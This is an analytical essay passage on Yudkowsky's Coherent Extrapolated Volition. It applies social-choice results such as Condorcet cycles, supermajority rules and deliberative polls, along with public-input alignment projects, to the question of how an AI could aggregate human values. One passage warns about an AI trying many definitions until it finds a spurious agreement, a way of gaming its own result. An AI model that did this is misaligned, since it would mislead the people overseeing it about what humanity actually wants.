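- B: each person decides whether to age.
- C: the AI leaves ageing alone.

Everyone now has a clear and consistent ranking. Of the 100 people, 35 rank A over B over C. Another 33 rank B over C over A, because they value choice and would rather grow old than have youth forced on them. The other 32 rank C over A over B. They want ageing to continue, but think the worst outcome would be a society split between people who age and people who don't.

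When the AI compares the policies in pairs, A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Whichever policy it picks, about two thirds of the people prefer one of the others. List's *Social Choice Theory* traces this discovery to the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

Voting in rounds doesn't help, because whoever sets the order of the comparisons chooses the policy. If the AI compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B.

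### Judges who disagree about a contract

A group can contradict itself in a similar way when it judges statements instead of ranking options. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, describes a legal version. A court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant did what it forbade. Three judges might vote like this:

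| | Valid contract? | Did what it forbade? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge on a court is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for liability and a majority rejects liability. An AI could face the same problem if it asked which statements most people would accept after extrapolation. Most might want to end ageing, most might agree that ending ageing would require a limit on births, and most might reject any such limit.

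The court could vote on the first two questions and work out the third from the answers, which would make the defendant liable. If it voted on liability alone, it would find him not liable. In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) study procedures that take questions in order and use earlier answers to constrain later ones. These procedures never produce contradictory answers, but the order can change the result. In their example, three members of a government vote on whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether to adopt the principle of acting if and only if it has the weapons. If they vote on the weapons and the principle first, they conclude that they should not act. If they vote on the action and the principle first, they conclude that the country has the weapons, although two of the three members think it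 doesn't.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. When a group must judge two independent statements and whether both are true, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all the people alike and all the statements alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved a similar theorem about rankings. With three or more options, no method can turn every combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, preventing any one person from dictating the result, and comparing any two options using only people's rankings of those two.

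D. Gale objected to the last condition in a review of Arrow's book, reprinted in *Selected Mathematical Reviews* (2022). Suppose two people rank 100 options. One puts x first and y last, and the other puts y first and x second. It seems reasonable for the group to prefer x. If both keep their first choices, but the first person moves y up to second and the other moves x down to last, the group should apparently prefer y. Arrow's condition requires the same answer in both cases, because neither person has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

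CEV doesn't have to meet this condition, since Yudkowsky wants stronger wishes to count for more. An AI that gave each policy a total score on one fixed scale could never produce a cycle, because if A scored higher than B and B scored higher than C, A would also score higher than C. But cycles are possible if the AI only counts how many people prefer one policy to another, or if weights such as clarity change from one comparison to the next.

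### Cycles in real elections

*On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) looks for cycles in surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries. Barbaro and Kurella converted voters' ratings of how much they liked up to nine parties or candidates into rankings, then checked whether any one of them would beat each of the others in a majority vote.

The researchers found a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, in all 212 parliamentary elections and 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, where majority preferences formed a cycle, but that may have been due to who happened to answer the survey. When the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from the Peruvian responses, about 70% had no such cycle. Across all the elections, only five of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

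Barbaro and Kurella suspect that cycles are rare because voters mostly place parties on a line from left to right and like a party less the further it is from their own position. They couldn't test this properly because there were too few cycles to compare with the other cases.

The policies on ageing also form a line, with B as the compromise in the middle. The cycle arises because 32 people rank the compromise last. If they preferred C to B and B to A instead, B would beat A by 65 to 35 and C by 68 to 32, and the AI could let everyone choose for themselves.

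These results are reassuring about national elections, but less so about CEV. Voters choose among a few familiar parties, while people's extrapolated wishes might concern the whole future and differ in many ways at once. Discussion may bring people closer to a shared ordering, but a specification can't depend on this.

### A consistent majority that includes inconsistent people

Majority preferences can also be consistent when many individuals' preferences are not. Suppose 51 people rank A over B over C, while the other 49 prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. All 100 people prefer A to B and B to C, and 51 prefer A to C. The majority ranking is therefore A, B, C, and the AI reaches it without filtering out anyone's wishes.

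If we swap the numbers, so that 51 people have the cycle and 49 are consistent, the majority preference has a cycle too. Repairing people's preferences can therefore help the group, but it doesn't guarantee a consistent result and isn't always necessary. A designer also can't assume that people will agree once they are all rational, because individual consistency and agreement are separate problems.

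### Raising the bar

Requiring more than a simple majority can prevent cycles. With k options, a rule that needs more than (k − 1)/k of the people to prefer one option to another can't produce a cycle. For three options, that means more than two thirds.

The reason is that someone with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three links in a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Supporting all three would mean having the cycle themselves. So 100 consistent people can give the three links at most 200 votes in total, and in our example they give exactly that: 67 + 68 + 65 = 200. If more than two thirds of them supported each link, the total would be more than 200. The same argument works for a longer cycle of k links, since a consistent person can support at most k − 1 of them.

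The required majority must be *more* than two thirds. If 99 people split evenly between the three rankings, each link in the cycle gets 66 votes, so a requirement of exactly two thirds would still allow the cycle. Dietrich and List derive the result from a more general theorem and credit it to Craven (1971) and to Ferejohn and Grether's *On a Class of Rational Social Decision Procedures* (1974).

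With this bar, the AI accepts that A beats B and B beats C, but not that C beats A, because 65 votes are too few. A is then the only unbeaten policy, so the AI would end ageing for everyone.

This is a strange result, since 65 of the 100 people would rather the AI left ageing alone. The same result can also come about gradually. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives two purposes for supermajority requirements: they protect the status quo from accidental majorities, and they keep it from changing in a cycle. Suppose C is the status quo. B can replace it with 68 votes, and then A can replace B with 67, but C can't return with only 65. The AI avoids a cycle but gets stuck on A, which most people like less than C. A designer could prevent this by also requiring each new policy to beat C by a simple majority, in which case the AI would stop at B.

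The larger problem is that the bar rises with the number of options. It is 75% for four options, 90% for ten and 99% for 100. With 100 people and 100 options, everyone has to agree. An AI choosing between possible futures has far more than 100 options, so a bar high enough to rule out every cycle would usually leave it with no answer.

A cleverer way of counting votes might not help. Blair and Pollak (1982) proved that if a voting rule avoids cycles and meets Arrow's conditions on the range of rankings, unanimous preferences and comparing pairs separately, then whenever there are more options than people, somebody can veto at least some of the choices between pairs. As the number of options grows, the share of choices this person can veto approaches 100%. The most promising solution is to use information that rankings leave out, such as the strength of people's wishes.

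### Contradictions that survive a high bar

High bars can also fail when people are judging statements. List shows that four consistent people can produce 75% majorities for four statements that can't all be true. Here is a version about ageing:

1. We should end ageing.
2. Everyone should have as many children as they like.
3. The population should stay the same size.
4. We can't have all three.

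Each person rejects a different statement and accepts the other three. For example, somebody who thinks people will want few children might accept the first three and reject the fourth. Each person's views are consistent, but each statement has 75% support. Requiring more than 75% support would rule out this contradiction, but a contradiction between five statements could still pass, because each could have 80% support.

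List suggests the more modest aim of avoiding the most obvious contradictions. A contradiction between two statements is blatant, while one that appears only when you combine 1,589 of them is easier to tolerate. Requiring more than two thirds agreement rules out contradictions among three or fewer statements, and requiring more than 90% rules out those among ten or fewer. A designer who can't get full consistency can therefore choose how obvious a contradiction the AI must avoid.

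Consistent judgments can also leave out something that follows from them. Suppose 80% of people want to end ageing, and 80% agree that ending ageing would require a limit on births. If the people who reject the first statement are all different from those who reject the second, only 60% accept both. If only those 60% want a limit, an AI with a bar of 75% accepts that ageing should end and that this requires a limit on births, but not that there should be a limit. It doesn't contradict itself, because it has no view on the limit. Dietrich and List show that if every statement has to meet the same bar, and three or more can conflict in the way that the first two here conflict with rejecting a limit, only unanimity guarantees that the group also accepts what follows from its judgments.

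An AI could instead adjust the bar to fit people's actual opinions. *Local Supermajorities* (Cariani, 2015) explores two rules of this kind for judgments about connected questions. In the example with the three policies, such a rule might start the bar at a simple majority and raise it only until the cycle broke, just past 65%. That would leave fewer questions unanswered, but people would not know how much support a proposal needed until the AI had counted their views.

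The AI doesn't have to remove every cycle from each person's preferences before it can require a high level of agreement. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, assume only that each person has at least one option that they would not swap for any of the others. They show that the group will then always have an option that no winning coalition wants to replace, if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number. This is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common.

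If any 67 of 100 people can form a winning coalition, any three such coalitions share at least one member, because each leaves out at most 33 people. Four coalitions may have no member in common, so the Nakamura number is 4. With three options, there is therefore always one that no winning coalition wants to replace, as long as each person has an option they are content to keep. Otherwise, each option would have a winning coalition that wanted to replace it, and anyone in all three coalitions would be content with none of the options. Someone who loves olives on pizza but prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion therefore causes no problem if olives are available.

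### Two thirds of whom?

After the AI had repaired people's false beliefs, 35 of the 100 wanted to end ageing, 20 opposed it, 15 were muddled and 30 were indifferent. Whether the 35 supporters are a majority depends on whom the AI compares them with:

| The AI counts | Share in favour | More than half? | More than two thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 55 people with clear views | 64% | Yes | No |
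| Those 55 and the 15 muddled opponents | 50% | No | No |
| All 100 people | 35% | No | No |

The 2004 definition fits the first row best, because only active agreement and disagreement count, and muddled opposition is given less weight. But if the AI ignores indifferent people, a tiny group can change everyone's life. If three people wanted to turn the sky green, one objected and 96 didn't mind, the proposal would have 75% support among those with a preference. A specification might therefore also require a minimum number of active supporters.

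These figures don't account for the strength of people's wishes. With the illustrative scores of 75 for ending ageing and 83 against, support has 47% of the total, short of even a simple majority. To get more than two thirds of the total, support must score more than twice as much as the opposition. The ten original supporters would need a strength of more than 14 for that, compared with 5 in the earlier example.

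Yudkowsky comes closest to naming a figure when he gives the example of about 80% of people agreeing, which he thought might be enough to write the successor to the first procedure. The figure is only an illustration, but 80% agreement would be hard to reach on questions where people really disagree, and even requiring that much would rule out cycles only among four or fewer options.

### More agreement for yes than for no

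Kenneth May's theorem supports a simple majority when there are only two options. List explains that majority rule is the only rule that accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie when somebody changes their vote. A rule that requires two-thirds support for one option treats the options differently, because the other option wins if that threshold isn't met. List notes that this can be justified when there is a presumption in favour of one option, such as a defendant's innocence.

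Yudkowsky wanted a presumption of this kind. In his 2004 essay, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a specific future. It needs more agreement when it wants to steer people into a narrower set of futures, and less when the set it wants to avoid is narrower. In the latter case, it can also heed warnings from more distant extrapolated selves.

We could combine both parts of the rule by requiring more agreement the more the AI would rule out. Suppose it could divide the possible futures into 100 equal parts, and needed 50% support plus half a percentage point for each part it excluded. Banning one part would need 50.5% support, while steering everyone into one part, which excludes the other 99, would need 99.5%.

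This measure makes it harder to lower the bar by rewording a proposal. Supporters of ending ageing could say they want to prevent death from old age, while opponents could say they want to prevent a world in which no generation makes way for the next. The AI should look at which futures each proposal rules out, not at whether it is described as prevention. Policy B ("nobody has to age") leaves more futures open than policy A ("nobody ages"), so it should need less agreement. But someone still has to decide how to divide up the futures and how much each part counts, as with the futures that differed only in the colour of their curtains.

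A simpler test is to ask what would happen if the AI did nothing, and to require more agreement for any change from that outcome. This test favours existing wrongs. Suppose a society uses forced labour, and 58 people want to end it, 32 want to keep it and 10 don't mind. Opponents make up 64% of those with a preference, so a two-thirds rule would leave forced labour in place.

That would also conflict with one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for extrapolating people. He wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to find practices that seem harmless to us but will horrify our descendants, as slavery horrifies us. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If the AI needed overwhelming agreement to interfere with anything people already do, it could discover such a practice and be unable to stop it.

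Yudkowsky's rule could also apply to practices that already exist, since a future self who warns us that we will regret something could be talking about one of them. The AI could then stop forced labour with fairly modest agreement, but would need much more agreement to decide what kind of economy should replace it. This seems the best reading of his rule, but it won't settle every case. If some people want the AI to stop others from keeping chimpanzees, the owners could ask it to prevent interference with their property, and the essay doesn't explain how to weigh these requests against each other.

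Waiting can do permanent damage too. The presumption of innocence makes sense if it is worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go free. Caution makes sense for a very powerful AI for a similar reason, because some of its mistakes would be irreversible. But if it left the question of ageing open for 50 years, many of the people who wanted to end ageing would have died.

### When people do not agree

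When people disagree, Yudkowsky would usually have the AI leave the choice to them, as with pizza toppings, or keep the options open until they decide. But some choices affect everyone, and doing nothing is also a choice. On Arbital, he imagines that two people want juice and you can bring only one kind. He thinks you should look for a kind that both of them like and that isn't poisonous. If there isn't one, he suggests finding a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and perhaps flipping a coin to decide who gets their way. He doesn't think their lack of a coherent shared preference is a reason to bring no juice at all.

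The example suggests separating choices the AI can leave alone from those it has to make. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and there were two equally good ways to deflect it, the AI shouldn't let it hit while waiting for 80% of people to prefer one of them. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the 2004 essay when he guessed that people would want a CEV to satisfice, or find something good enough instead of the best possible option. He had in mind emergency first aid for civilisation, where people could agree that they wanted help without agreeing about the ideal future.

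An AI that found no agreement on anything could try another definition of what people want. Yudkowsky thought this was acceptable but dangerous. He would let the AI extrapolate people far enough that their medium-distance wishes cohered and didn't conflict with warnings from their more distant selves. If that failed, it could try once more with its calculations in a different order. If that also failed, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense.

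He set several conditions on this search. The AI may look only for agreement, not for agreement on something in particular. It should try only a few definitions and accept one that works well enough, rather than search for the one that produces the most agreement. It must never force people's volitions to agree. Finally, a "Last Judge", a person who can approve or stop the result, should check that it makes sense.

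The more definitions an AI tries, the more likely it is to find a false agreement, because a bad model of people can produce agreement by accident. If each definition independently has a 5% chance of doing this, an AI that tries three has a 14% chance of finding at least one false agreement, and one that tries 20 has a 64% chance. Yudkowsky gives a related warning on Arbital against trying a dozen definitions of CEV, because the one that finally passed would probably still have flaws, all of them hidden.

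Letting an AI search over even the distance of the extrapolation is risky. An AI that looks for any agreement is less biased than the al-Qaeda programmers, who hoped for agreement on Islam, but it could still extrapolate until it reached versions of people who agreed only because they had lost most of what made them different. This is another reason to fix the distance in advance.

If every attempt fails, the AI should shut down safely and leave the programmers to think again. How safe this is depends on how dangerous the world is without the AI, a problem Yudkowsky recognized. He suggested giving the programmers perhaps three tries, but added that continuing might be better than giving up and letting humanity perish, even if people accused the programmers of rigging the result.

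### Rules that are too hard to replace

Yudkowsky demoted his rules on agreement because he worried that they would create too much inertia, leaving people stuck with the programmers' first attempt at a procedure. Suppose the 100 people all want to replace it, but 40 want one successor, 35 want another and 25 want a third. Each group would rather keep the first procedure for now than let a rival's successor take over. No successor gets more than 40% support against the first procedure, so it continues to govern everyone, even though nobody wants to keep it permanently.

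A compromise between the groups might not be much better. Yudkowsky said he would like to live in a world that required compromise on ordinary rules but not on the rules for making rules. If people have to compromise on how to stop compromising, they will probably never stop. He therefore wanted a win strong enough for the first procedure to be completely rewritten.

He also thought the first procedure should avoid steps that people can't reverse. This is a good argument for starting with a fairly low bar. Under majority rule, 51 of the 100 people can adopt a two-thirds rule, but once that rule is in place, 60 people who want to return to majority rule can't do it.

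But a low bar also allows an irreversible change, because the same 51 people could write a successor that permanently takes away everyone else's say. Yudkowsky never decided how strong a win to require. A designer could set a lower bar for successors that people can later replace and a higher one for those they can't. The AI would then have to predict whether people could replace a successor in practice, as well as whether its rules would allow it.

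## Testing whether better-informed people agree more

Setting a threshold would be much easier if correcting people's wishes also led them to agree more. If 95 of the 100 people wanted the same thing once they had their facts right, nearly any threshold would give the same result. It would hardly matter whether "coherent" meant removing bad wishes or measuring agreement. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to hope for such agreement.

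### Reasons to expect agreement

Yudkowsky lists four sources of disagreement that extrapolation might remove. People guess differently about simple facts. They settle for poor solutions when better ones exist. They act on impulses that would matter less if they were more like the people they wish they were. They also make decisions they wouldn't want an AI to count as part of their volition. If Fred and Steve are quarrelling over which box holds the diamond, opening both boxes ends the quarrel. A quarrel caused by Fred's hatred of Steve might end when Fred becomes the person he hopes to be.

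His comparison of Gandhi and King to photons in a laser adds a reason that doesn't depend on anyone becoming kinder. Suppose the 100 people belong to two camps of 50. Everyone wants the other camp to suffer and their own camp to be left alone, both with a strength of 5. Everyone also wants children to be safe, but only with a strength of 1. If all these wishes are perfectly clear, the illustrative score for making either camp suffer is 250 in favour and 250 against. The score for protecting children is 100 in favour and none against, so the AI acts on that wish, which is weaker but shared by everyone.

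The hatreds cancel only because the camps are the same size. With 90 people in one and ten in the other, the larger camp would win by 450 to 50. Goodwill doesn't always lead people to want the same thing, either. Some of the 20 settled opponents of ending ageing may love their grandchildren and want to leave room for them, while supporters love theirs and don't want them to grow old.

Yudkowsky guessed that the more obvious a need was, the more likely people's volitions would be to converge. If he was right, people are more likely to agree about an emergency than about an ideal society. He also thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single grand theory of what to care about for everyone to find.

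### Aumann's theorem

One reader of the proposal supported the argument about facts with a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and correctly update them on the evidence each sees. Suppose also that their current estimates of how likely something is are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Aumann proved that the two estimates must then be equal, even if the people have seen different evidence and never share it.

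The reader reasoned that extrapolated people would be perfect reasoners with a shared pool of knowledge, so they would have to agree about facts. This depends heavily on their starting with the same probabilities. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that people who stopped ageing would stay healthy, and Fred thinks the chance is 10%. Both then read a study whose result is nine times as likely if people would stay healthy as if they wouldn't. Ana should now be 90% confident and Fred 50%, although neither has made a mistake. After a second, independent study of the same strength, they should be at about 99% and 90%. With enough evidence their different starting points would hardly matter, but some questions, such as what happens after death, may never have enough.

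People could agree on all the facts and still disagree about values. Fred could become certain that people would stay healthy and still think that each generation should make way for the next. The reader accepted this, and expected volitions to cohere only as far as people share basic goals. The reader used "basic goals" to mean the low-level likes and dislikes behind people's moral opinions. The existence of masochists seemed to show that people differ even in these likes and dislikes.

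Another reader replied that most masochists don't think everyone should be a masochist. An AI can treat that kind of difference as a matter of personal taste, like a preference in pizza. The problem is harder when people's basic goals include how everyone else should live.

### Disputes that might survive

A reader on LessWrong listed some of the biggest disagreements in human history, including slavery, abortion, whether regions may secede, who should pay tax, how generous the state should be to people unable to look after themselves, and whether women may dress as they like and have jobs. The reader thought extrapolation would settle none of these, though it might settle some religious disputes, but only for believers whose real aim is to get into heaven. Believers who had made their religion's values their own would keep them whatever they learned about heaven.

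This seems too pessimistic about some items on the list. Most people now condemn slavery, although laws and wars, as well as arguments, helped to end it. A dispute about tax is partly about what the tax would do to wages, and better information could settle that part. But people can agree on every fact about how a foetus develops and still disagree about when it has a claim to protection.

The strong claim about convergence is that everybody would reach the same values. The weaker claim is that people's extrapolated values would differ but overlap somewhere, and that the AI could act on the overlap. A critic tentatively accepted the weaker claim, but expected the overlap to be so small that the AI would do almost nothing. That would be a serious problem if the AI needed unanimity. The 2004 definition requires only strong agreement without strong opposition, so the AI could probably act on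 more wishes than unanimity would allow.

The same critic noticed that people who predict the result of extrapolation tend to expect others to adopt their views. For example, someone who believes in leaving other people alone expects religious conservatives to become more tolerant. The critic asked whether such a person expects to give up as many of their own convictions, and whether they can name any. This is a good test for a designer, because anyone who expects to be right about everything is probably describing their own values instead of predicting humanity's.

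Correcting false beliefs can also reduce agreement, since people sometimes agree only because they share a mistake. Of the 60 people who first opposed ending ageing, for example, 25 changed sides once the AI had corrected a false belief. Longer reflection could also reduce agreement if small differences between people grew over the years, as they do between the Ana who becomes a nun and the Ana who becomes an atheist.

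### A weekend of discussion

Researchers can give people information and time to talk, then see whether they agree more, though they can't extrapolate anyone's volition. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts and policymakers who disagree with one another. They then answer the interview questions again.

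*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed 13 issues from nine of these polls, each with 132 to 343 people. Six polls were about electricity in Texas. The others covered the British monarchy, whether Australia should become a republic, and two local questions in New Haven, one about an airport and one about sharing property tax between towns.

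The researchers wanted to know whether people came to see the options as points on a single line. They did not expect everyone to prefer the same option. Coal, for example, is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Someone who cares most about cost might rank them coal, gas, wind, while someone who cares most about clean air might rank them in the reverse order. These two people disagree about what to build, but both see the choice as a trade-off between cost and clean air.

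A ranking fits the line if the person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If everyone's ranking fits the same line, majority votes can't produce a cycle, and the favourite of the person in the middle is a natural compromise.

For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people and calculated the share of the sample it fitted. That share rose by about ten percentage points on average over the 13 issues. The largest rise was on property tax in New Haven, from 52% to 80%. On the three issues that had already received a lot of public attention (the monarchy, the republic and the airport), the share stayed practically the same overall.

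Participants who knew more at the end showed a rise of about 15 points, compared with five for the others. This suggests that learning helped, and that people weren't just copying politicians they liked. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers did not choose at random who would learn more.

List and colleagues measured agreement on the answer by squaring the share of people who put each option first and adding up the squares. This index is 1 if everybody has the same favourite, and falls as people divide more evenly between the options. It rose on only four of the 13 issues, and fell by 0.046 on average.

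In the poll for one Texas utility, 69% of those who named a single favourite initially wanted new wind or solar plants. After the weekend only 29% did, and 51% preferred energy conservation. The agreement index fell from 0.519 to 0.369, while the share of people whose rankings fitted a line rose from 41% to 56%. Some of the fall may be due to people who had no single favourite at first, since the number who named one rose from 149 to 224.

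In Australia, by contrast, agreement rose after the discussion, although slightly fewer rankings fitted a line. Beforehand, 52% of those with a favourite wanted the people to elect the president directly, and 21% wanted parliament to appoint one. Afterwards, 64% wanted parliament to appoint the president. Information can therefore increase agreement on a particular question, but these polls give no reason to expect that it will in general.

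The same index falls when the AI corrects the false belief held by 25 of the 100 people. Before the correction, 10 people are for ending ageing, 60 are against and 30 are indifferent, so the index is 0.46. Afterwards, 35 are for, 35 are against (including the 15 who are muddled) and 30 are indifferent, so it is about 0.34.

A shared line can still help when nobody changes their favourite. The cycle over the three policies on ageing arose because 32 people ranked individual choice last. If discussion persuaded 18 of them to prefer it to ending ageing for everyone, individual choice would beat both of the other policies. But it would still be the first choice of only 33 people, well short of the strong agreement in Yudkowsky's definition.

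### When discussion drives people apart

Since the 1960s, social psychologists have found that people who lean the same way often lean further that way after talking to one another. They call this group polarisation. One explanation is that members of such a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that they want to seem at least as committed as the rest of the group.

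Suppose we measure views on ending ageing from −10 to 10. Supporters at 3 talk only to other supporters and move to 5, while opponents at −3 talk only to other opponents and move to −5. People in each group may feel that they agree more than ever, but the gap between the groups has grown from 6 to 10.

Deliberative polls are designed to avoid some of this. The organisers assign people to small groups at random, and train moderators to make sure everyone takes part, nobody dominates, and the group considers all sides. The moderators also try not to steer people towards consensus. So the polls and the research on polarisation are compatible, because the effect of discussion depends heavily on who takes part and what they hear.

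This complicates the clause about having "grown up farther together". The AI may end up with several camps, each united and hostile to the others, if it lets extrapolated people choose their own company, but if it mixes them at random, it models a society that has never existed. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could leave out social influences that people would not want it to extrapolate, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. He doesn't say who should grow up with whom. A designer who chose the groups after seeing which arrangement produced the most agreement would be rigging the result.

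### Looking for shared values for AI

AI companies and research groups have also looked for values that many people share to guide language models. These projects work with what people say now, but they face the same choices about which views to leave out and how to count agreement.

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules and voted on one another's. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive statements, and statements they considered irrelevant. One statement removed as irrelevant was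 that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no way to do.

The researchers then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance that a random member of one group would agree with it by the same chance for the other group:

score = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2)

The score can be low even when almost everyone agrees. Suppose 99% of the 900 people in one group agree with a statement, as do 60% of the 100 people in the other. About 95% of all the voters agree, but the score is only 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, so this one would fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. It is true that a minority can't add a rule of its own, but under this formula a fairly small group can block a rule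 that most voters support.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups and about 0.66 if there are four, so it could miss the cut-off just because the researchers had divided people more finely. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, rather than by deciding how much agreement is enough.

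They found that people mostly agreed. The median score was 0.70, and about half of the concepts in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. Compared with a model trained on Anthropic's principles, one trained on the public's showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. But the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. People who all want a chatbot to be honest and kind may disagree about what it should do when it can't be both.

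Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a Google DeepMind system that helps small groups agree on the wording of a statement. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes down their opinion on a social or political question. The system drafts a statement for the whole group, then revises it after the members criticise it. The researchers trained the system to maximise the group's approval ratings, so it can leave out a view if including it would lower approval too much, whether or not the view is mistaken.

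The 5,734 participants in the experiments often changed their views and moved closer together, whereas people who only shared their opinions with one another did not become less divided. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. It adds that the AI presented the majority's position better than the mediators did, but did not differ significantly from them in how well it included the minority's.

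These results show more convergence than the deliberative polls, but they measure whether people endorse a statement, and people can endorse a well-written statement because it leaves out what they disagree about. Supporters and opponents of ending ageing could both approve of the sentence "Society should take the needs of older people seriously", but their approval wouldn't help the AI decide whether to end ageing. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models help people deliberate.

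The Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a method closer to extrapolation, since it asks people which values are wiser. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) sets aside preferences, goals and norms, and collects descriptions of people's values on cards. These cards form a "moral graph", in which each link joins two cards, one of which people consider wiser than the other in a particular situation. For example, when a frightened teenager asks for advice, people might judge that helping the teenager work out what matters to them is wiser than telling them what to do.

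This method measures agreement about which values are improvements. Two people who started with different values might agree that a third value was wiser than both, which a vote on their original values would not reveal. The method also avoids having the designers define wisdom, as Yudkowsky wanted. But people still judge as their present selves, so a link in the graph is at most the first step of the process he described, in which each wiser self chooses the next definition of wisdom. People who would send the teenager to church and people who would send the teenager to LessWrong could also draw the link in opposite directions.

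OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's views with the company's existing Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts that OpenAI had chosen. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

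This 80% measures how well people agreed with the Model Spec, as interpreted by a model, so it has little to do with Yudkowsky's example of 80% of people agreeing on a proposition. Suppose Ana and Fred answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and each agrees with the model on 80. They agree with each other on all 100 if they disagree with the model on the same 20 questions, but on only 60 if they never disagree with it on the same question.

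OpenAI looked for preferences shared across the group and left disagreements for later research. It adopted some of the proposals, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. Proposals to change the highest-level rules were less likely to succeed. OpenAI has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback. This is a reasonable way to improve a product's rules, but it is only consultation because the company can reject the result, whereas CEV is supposed to let humanity decide.

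### Fifty years and two days

None of this research comes close to the process that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to approximate, which involved new knowledge, a year of thought and fifty years of growing up. The deliberative polls lasted only a weekend. Participants' scores on factual questions rose by about 22 percentage points on average, but at the Texas utility where support for wind and solar fell, people still got more than a third of the questions wrong after the discussion.

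The studies also bear mainly on the first two of Yudkowsky's four sources of disagreement, mistakes about facts and poor reasoning. Participants did not become more like the people they wished to be, and no AI set aside hatreds they disowned. A weekend of discussion would not reveal convergence that depended on those changes, or deep differences that took decades to appear. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether ideal extrapolation would lead people to agree, though they do count against assuming that information alone will bring people together.

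Deliberative polls may be more useful for checking an AI's predictions. Before the weekend, the AI could predict what each participant would want at the end of it, and the researchers could compare the predictions with what people said. An AI that couldn't foresee the Texans' move from wind and solar power to conservation shouldn't be trusted to predict what they would want after fifty years. Passing the test would show that the AI's model of people was right about changes over a weekend, which anyone can check, but it wouldn't prove that the AI could make the longer prediction.

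## Protecting minorities and limiting people who wish harm

Some people might still want things that would be terrible for others, even after the AI has corrected every mistake it can find. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might care about being nice after extrapolation. The selfish 80% would not vote to make themselves miserable, but they might adopt a rule that lets anyone with computing power use it as they like, including to create conscious beings and torture them. Among the voters, only the 20% who care about fairness would be worse off, and the victims would have no vote because they would not exist yet. The 80% could also rewrite the procedure to count only themselves, or make sure that the other 20% grew up to be selfish too.

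Yudkowsky called this a real possibility but refused to add a rule against it. He thought extra rules would make the procedure more complicated and more likely to contain errors, and might forbid something that made more sense than the programmers realised. He saw little point in consulting humanity if the programmers meant to adjust the procedure until they liked the result. People might also have grown kinder without interference, in which case the programmers would have spoiled humanity's chance to decide for itself because they didn't trust other people.

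### Why not write a bill of rights?

Christian Rovner, the questioner who disliked letting majorities overrule minorities, wanted the procedure to prevent this regardless of what anyone thought. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only by asking people, because those rights aren't recorded anywhere else. He argued that if most people, once extrapolated, don't recognise a right that Rovner recognises, then writing that right into the procedure gives Rovner's view power over theirs. Rovner answered that he wanted minorities to have power only over themselves, and concluded that he must be a pure libertarian. He added that libertarianism is about not imposing one's views. Yudkowsky told him that he should therefore not impose libertarianism on humankind either.

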